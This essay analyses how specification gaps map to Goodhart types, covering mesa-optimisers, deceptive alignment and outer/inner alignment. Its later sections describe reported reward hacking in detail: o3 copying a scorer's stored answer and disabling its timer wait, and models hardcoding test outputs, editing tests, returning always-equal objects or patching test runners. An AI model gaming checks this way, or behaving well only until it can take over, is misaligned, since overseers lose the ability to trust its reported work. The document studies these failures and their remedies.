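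Many systems involve both selection and control. A chess program gets only one try at each move in a real game, but it chooses that move by searching through thousands of imagined ones. Demski came to suspect that selection and control were two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. He also observed that reinforcement learning grew out of the problem of acting well while learning, although developers often use it to search offline for a good agent.

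Selection alone can produce a tampering agent. Suppose the designers run a large number of randomly moving agents in Rocks and Diamonds and keep the one with the highest reward. With enough agents, the winner will be one that happened to step on the diamond tile. By Garrabrant's test this isn't causal Goodhart, because the problem remains under sampling, since W varies within the sample. Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal mistakes can produce regressional or extremal effects under selection. Switching the tile can therefore be causal Goodhart when considered as the agent's action and extremal Goodhart when considered as a result of training.

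Manheim reached conclusions close to Krakovna and Kumar's in a series of posts that used a rocket as the example. During selection, when engineers search for a design and a flight path, regressional and extremal effects are the main danger. For example, the most fuel-efficient route might go around the sun and kill the crew with its heat. During control, when the rocket is in flight, causal effects matter more because the guidance system can't go back to the start and try again. But he also gave an example of causal Goodhart during selection, in which test launches could leave so much debris in space that later tests risk collisions. Manheim identified causal effects by irreversible change, which can happen during both selection and control.

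Demski replied that Goodhart's law might not apply to controllers, except perhaps in the causal case. A selection process gets explicit feedback, and an observer can compare that feedback with the process's purpose. With a controller, the observer usually infers the goal from the behaviour, so there is no separate proxy to compare it with. If a controller's code does contain an explicit objective, Demski expected it to be planning internally, which is a form of selection. He made an exception for reinforcement learning, which responds to a definite reward signal. The Goodhart-like failure there is wireheading, and he had never felt comfortable assigning it to any of the four types.

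He endorsed all this only weakly. After Manheim answered, he backed away from the claim that the categories should not apply to controllers, though he still thought that applying them was more complicated. He now suggested that wireheading makes sense only if the system has partial access to the true value and then severs the connection. This fits some kinds of tampering better than others. In another version of Rocks and Diamonds, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. When the pictures fill its whole view, real diamonds no longer affect its reward, so it has cut the arrow from U* to U. The agent that sets both parameters to +1 still earns reward for diamonds, because it leaves the arrow from U* intact and uses the one from W.

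### Goals that arise in training

A correctly coded system may not behave as its designers expect, because it still has to learn. In an update to their post, Krakovna and Kumar put mesa-optimisers in this last gap, alongside robustness problems, rather than between design and implementation. Their reason is that a system can acquire the wrong objective even when the implementation specification matches the ideal one. DeepMind (2022) later made the same point about *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal despite a correct specification.

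Unsafe exploration is quite different from mesa-optimisation, because a mesa-optimiser contains an objective of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) note in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that an observer can infer an objective from the behaviour of anything, even a bottle cap, which behaves as though it aimed to behave like a bottle cap. Similarly, if a robot falls over while exploring, its revealed specification may favour falling over, but the robot has no internal objective of doing so.

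Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the *base optimiser*. It searches for network parameters φ that produce good behaviour, or policy, π:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\varphi)\right], \qquad \pi_\varphi = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \varphi)\right]$$

Training scores a system's behaviour by the base objective but never scores the mesa-objective that produces that behaviour. Suppose a system is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It would get the same training score whether it learned to reach doors or to reach red things. Krakovna and Kumar suggest treating this as a specification problem one level down, where the base objective corresponds to U* and the mesa-objective to U. They match four kinds of misalignment to the four Goodhart types.

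| Kind of alignment | How the objectives relate in training | Example | Goodhart type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | They are nearly the same function | A network cannot represent the base objective exactly | Regressional |
| Side-effect | Pursuing the mesa-objective raises the base objective | A robot values sweeping dusty floors, so it later scatters dust to sweep again | Extremal |
| Instrumental | Pursuing the base objective raises the mesa-objective | A robot values dust in its vacuum cleaner, so it later sucks soil from a potted plant | Causal |
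| Deceptive | The model pursues the base objective only as a means to its own | A model behaves well in training to serve a different goal later | Adversarial |

The instrumental match is the most exact. Cleaning the floor and emptying a plant pot both put dust in the vacuum cleaner, which gives the graph U* → U ← W with the plant as W. The deceptive match agrees with *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which explains an AI's "treacherous turn" as adversarial Goodhart. In that account, the humans' proxy is good behaviour in situations where the AI is too weak to take over, and an AI with other plans has a reason to behave well in those situations.

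The match between side-effect alignment and extremal Goodhart is weaker. The sweeping robot resembles the boat that circles for points, so calling it extremal is at least consistent. But scattering dust is also an intervention that raises the number of dusty floors swept without making the room cleaner, which sounds causal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish side-effect from instrumental alignment by the direction of causation between the two objectives during training. The Goodhart types concern how that relationship later breaks, which the direction of causation doesn't determine. Hubinger and colleagues also allow for a more general case, in which a third factor raises both objectives, and Krakovna and Kumar's match doesn't cover it. Approximate alignment has the same problem as the ideal-model gap, because a network's approximation errors need not behave like noise.

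Hubinger and colleagues describe a further kind, *suboptimality alignment*, which the four-way match leaves out. They imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence. It cleans well because it wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It stops once it learns otherwise. Cleaning never reduced the amount of stuff, so there was no real relationship between proxy and goal for optimisation to break.

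Manheim's posts support the general idea of applying the Goodhart types to mesa-optimisers. He argued that all the classic failures can recur between a mesa-optimiser and the process that trained it, particularly when the mesa-optimiser is capable enough to get around that process's model of the world. He added that a cruder mesa-optimiser may fall into a Goodhart failure that the base optimiser would have avoided, if it treats as constant something that the base optimiser correctly models as variable.

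### Adversaries in every gap

Krakovna at first thought that adversarial Goodhart was an emergent problem, but she later wrote that this didn't seem right. In the post, adversarial Goodhart can occur in any of the first three gaps. Manheim and Garrabrant say that other agents can create Goodhart effects through any of the three other mechanisms.

Their simplest model shows how an adversary can exploit even regressional noise. The regulator's metric is the goal plus an error, U = U* + X, and the agent selects options by its own metric, G_A · X, where G_A is what the agent wants. For example, a supplier who knows the errors in a buyer's quality test might offer two sorts of product: profitable ones that the test overrates and unprofitable ones that it underrates. The range as a whole doesn't favour the supplier, but the buyer picks the products with the highest scores, which are mostly overrated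 and therefore mostly profitable for the supplier.

An adversary can also exploit the other gaps. *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes that manipulating a few situations with extreme proxy values is easier than manipulating all of them, so adversaries may take advantage of extremal Goodhart. The cobra breeders exploited causal Goodhart. In his reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim concluded that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failure modes brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination. His *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) emphasises that these failures can happen without anyone setting out to build rival systems.

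On this view, adversarial Goodhart has no gap of its own because it concerns who causes the failure, while the other three types concern how it happens. Even the range that Krakovna and Kumar give it looks too narrow. They end the range at the implementation specification, but they match deceptive alignment to adversarial Goodhart. A deceptive model arises in the gap after the implementation specification, so they can reconcile these claims only by treating the trained model as a separate system with its own chain of specifications.

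The defences don't correspond to the gaps either. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the proxy secret, as an employer might hide how it assesses staff, but doubts that this would work against a superintelligent adversary. Its only other suggestion is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries have little control over the result. For example, someone who wants to get to Mars could ask for the fastest possible trip, which might leave no time to build a dangerous superintelligence first. Garrabrant stresses that this is not a good plan. The fastest trip would probably involve acceleration that no passenger could survive, which is extremal Goodhart, and the usual defence against that is to optimise less.

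## Reception and use as a reasoning aid

Krakovna and Kumar ended their post by asking readers which matches were wrong, but few people replied. Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, was glad the post existed because he thought shared frameworks helped researchers connect their work. He also suggested one more match.

### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger connected the chain of specifications to two terms from his own paper. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) defines *outer alignment* as making sure that the base objective, the one used in training, fits what people want, and *inner alignment* as making sure that a mesa-optimiser's objective fits the base objective. Hubinger matched outer alignment to the gap between the ideal and design specifications, and inner alignment to the gap between the design and revealed specifications. He added that inner alignment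 is probably only part of the second gap, since a system can depart from its stated objective without containing a mesa-optimiser.

Krakovna agreed about inner alignment but doubted the match for outer alignment. She counted tampering as an outer alignment problem because it comes from flaws in how the base objective is implemented. For example, designers might state a sound reward but make a mistake in the code, and training might produce a model that pursues the reward as coded. Inner alignment has then succeeded, because the model's objective fits the one it was trained on, and the fault lies in the base objective.

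In her view, outer alignment covers the first three of the four gaps, from the ideal to the implementation specification, and inner alignment is part of the last. This is a good argument for a separate implementation level, because with only DeepMind's three specifications, the boundary between outer and inner alignment falls somewhere inside the gap between the design and revealed specifications.

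Knowing whether a problem is outer or inner does little to identify the type of Goodhart effect, though. Outer problems can be regressional, extremal or causal, and Krakovna and Kumar thought that a mesa-optimiser's objective could go wrong through any of the four types.

### The 2019 Review

LessWrong, a discussion site closely linked to the Alignment Forum, runs an annual vote on which older posts have held up. Under the rules in *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020), a post needed two nominations and a review to reach the ballot. One supporter of Krakovna and Kumar's post thought it did a really good job of connecting different frameworks. Another liked the diagrams and wanted people to review the post.

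Krakovna reviewed the mapping herself and still endorsed it. She wrote that working on it had clarified both classifications for her, and that the parts she couldn't match were usually the ones she was most confused about. But she had hoped for more comments proposing other matches, and she took the low engagement as evidence that connecting different classifications of safety problems was less valuable than she had thought.

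In *2019 Review*, Arnold and Habryka (2021) reported that 88 people had voted on 116 posts. They listed the top 15 according to the 61 voters with at least 1,000 karma, the site's reputation score. Krakovna and Kumar's post was not on the list, but two works they had built on were, with *Risks from Learned Optimization* second and *Selection vs Control* eleventh.

The vote is weak evidence about whether the mapping is right. In the comments on the 2019 review voting results, two voters said they had skipped many alignment posts because judging them was too hard or took too much effort. Another commenter replied that AI posts had received about as many nonzero votes as other posts. Krakovna's earlier list of specification gaming examples had done better, finishing among the top ten AI posts in the previous year's review. Readers may have found a list of examples easier to use than a classification.

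The number of comments doesn't fully support Krakovna's conclusion about engagement. She says the exercise helped the person doing it, and a reader who sees only the finished table misses most of that benefit.

### Who has used the mapping

A mirror of LessWrong lists ten posts and five comments that link to Krakovna and Kumar's essay, the latest from 2023. Several of the posts are announcements or round-ups, including a DeepMind hiring notice, a set of grant recommendations and the voting results. Manheim cites the essay as related reading at the start of his rocket series, but bases his argument on Demski's distinction between selection and control and on his own paper with Garrabrant.

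Steiner links to the mapping in two of the five posts in his sequence *Reducing Goodhart*. He later sorts Goodhart problems differently, by how the system gets its objective: from a hand-written reward, from human labels, from predicting people, or from inferring their preferences.

Steiner also wants to explain what goes wrong without comparing a system's behaviour to people's "True Values". He thinks human preferences are often vague and conflicting, and that people also have preferences about how to resolve those conflicts. This is a problem for a chain that begins with an ideal specification. If two designers of the mug robot disagree about how much a chip matters, there are two ideal specifications, and the same reward function may be closer to one than to the other. The problem matters less in simple cases like the circling boat, where Steiner says the programmers were just wrong about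 what the AI would do.

He also gives an example of a proxy that works. In the Atari game Breakout, bricks further back are worth more points, so an agent trained on the score favours them even when a person would rather finish the round quickly. The score and the designers' wishes differ slightly, but the game is too small to contain a disastrous way of scoring. A gap between two specifications therefore leads to a Goodhart failure only if the system has enough room to exploit it.

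*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* proposes sorting the public list of specification gaming examples by Goodhart type. If several people did this separately, they would also find out how often the definitions lead to the same answer. People have also continued to produce new classifications. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* builds on earlier work with causal diagrams and sorts the causes of Goodhart problems under the three headings in its title.

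### The authors' later categories

Krakovna and Kumar used broader categories in later work with colleagues. In 2020, they defined specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they listed avoiding reward tampering as one of the challenges in solving it. In the 2019 mapping, specification gaming and tampering belong to different gaps and have different Goodhart labels.

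Krakovna and Kumar also co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which describes goal misgeneralisation as "a specific form of robustness failure". In one experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner and collected negative reward. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent had learned to follow its partner. Goal misgeneralisation belongs in the same gap as mesa-optimisation but is broader, because it doesn't require the model to search for ways to reach an objective.

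*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a DeepMind paper co-written by Krakovna but not Kumar, gives two sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Specification gaming here includes the effects of flawed training data as well as flawed reward functions.

That leaves only one of the four gaps in the original chain as a boundary, and it is close to the boundary between outer and inner alignment. The broader categories are easier to apply, but they group a badly chosen reward with an overwritten one.

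### A set of questions

Krakovna and Kumar did not offer a procedure for diagnosing failures. The following questions are a reconstruction from their definitions.

1. Did the behaviour score well according to the code that ran? If not, the problem lies between implementation and revealed behaviour. It may be a robustness problem or a goal learned in training.
2. If it did score well, would it also have scored well under the objective as the designers stated it? If so, go to question 4.
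3. If not, did the system change something that produces or reports the score? If it did, this is tampering, which is causal Goodhart. If it exploited a bug without changing anything, the flaw is still in the implementation, but the Goodhart effect may be extremal.
4. Could the designers have written a better objective in the same formalism? If so, the problem is proxy design, which the mapping calls extremal. If not, it is model design, which the mapping calls regressional, although the error may not behave like noise.

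At every step, the failure is also adversarial if another agent with its own goal caused it.

### A coding agent and its scorer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented a suitable test case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (Von Arx, Chan and Barnes, 2025). It found that o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30.5 per cent) at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7 per cent) at HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the likely reason was that agents working on RE-Bench can usually see the whole scoring function.

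In one task, o3 had to write a faster version of a routine that runs on a graphics processor. The scorer checked the answer and measured how long the routine took. o3's code searched the running program for the correct answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. It also disabled the step that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish.

This scored well, so the answer to question 1 is yes. The stated task was to write a fast routine that does the computation, and o3's code did not do the computation, so the answer to question 2 is no. Disabling the timer's waiting step was clearly tampering, because it changed how the scorer measured time without making the routine faster.

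Copying the answer is harder to classify, because o3 did not change the scorer. The problem is proxy design if the stated objective is "return the right answer quickly", since o3 did that. If the objective is instead the written instructions, the problem is an implementation flaw, because the scorer should have kept its answer out of reach. Krakovna and Kumar define the design specification as a high-level description of what the system should execute, which favours the second reading.

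The answers to the questions also depend on whose objective is being traced. METR wrote the scorer, but OpenAI trained the model without using METR's scores. If OpenAI's training had rewarded similar exploits, the fault would lie in the training objective. If the training rewards were sound but the model still learned to raise any score it could see, this would be goal misgeneralisation. The record of one attempt isn't enough to tell which happened. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, because o3 answered no all ten times METR asked it whether this sort of behaviour fitted the user's intentions.

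### Special-casing the tests or changing the scorer

Coding agents can also pass tests without touching the scorer. In its 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes returned the values the tests expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests to fit its output.

A programmer might ask for a sorting function and supply ten tests. An agent could pass all ten by storing the expected answers in a function that can't sort anything else. If passing the tests is the stated objective, this is a proxy design problem, and the programmer can improve the proxy by adding tests. But a large enough table of stored answers can pass any fixed list of tests. If the formalism allows only fixed lists, some of the problem lies between the ideal and model specifications. Under the mapping, that part would count as regressional, even though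 the agent is exploiting a systematic omission.

If the agent instead edits the tests so that a broken function passes, it is tampering. The pass rate rises, but the function is no better at sorting.

Some cases fall between proxy design and tampering. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic paper, describes a program that returns a special object in place of an answer. When a test compares the object with the expected value, the object's own code always reports that they are equal. One could class this as proxy design, because a poor test accepts the output, or as tampering, because the agent has replaced the comparison that produces the score. The same paper describes an exploit that patches the test runner to report every test as passed, which is tampering on either view.

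The table works out how two common remedies would affect these exploits in an ordinary Python test suite.

| What the agent does | Add tests on inputs it hasn't seen | Run the scorer where its code can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Stores the answers to the visible tests | Catches it | No effect |
| Returns an object that equals everything | No effect | Catches it, if the program can return only plain data |
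| Patches the test runner | No effect, if the new tests use the same runner | Catches it |

The label helps a developer choose between these remedies. Isolating the scorer, for example, does not fix the problem of stored answers. The label is less useful for the special object, because people who disagree about whether it is tampering can still see that the comparison needs to happen somewhere else. In practice, a developer can deal with all three exploits without classifying them by running unseen tests in an isolated scorer.

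MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a remedy that doesn't depend on the type of exploit. After finding that a model which learned to cheat on its training tasks became misaligned in other ways, they added a line to the training instructions telling the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The added line changed what the model learned from exploiting flaws in the tests, without fixing any of those flaws.
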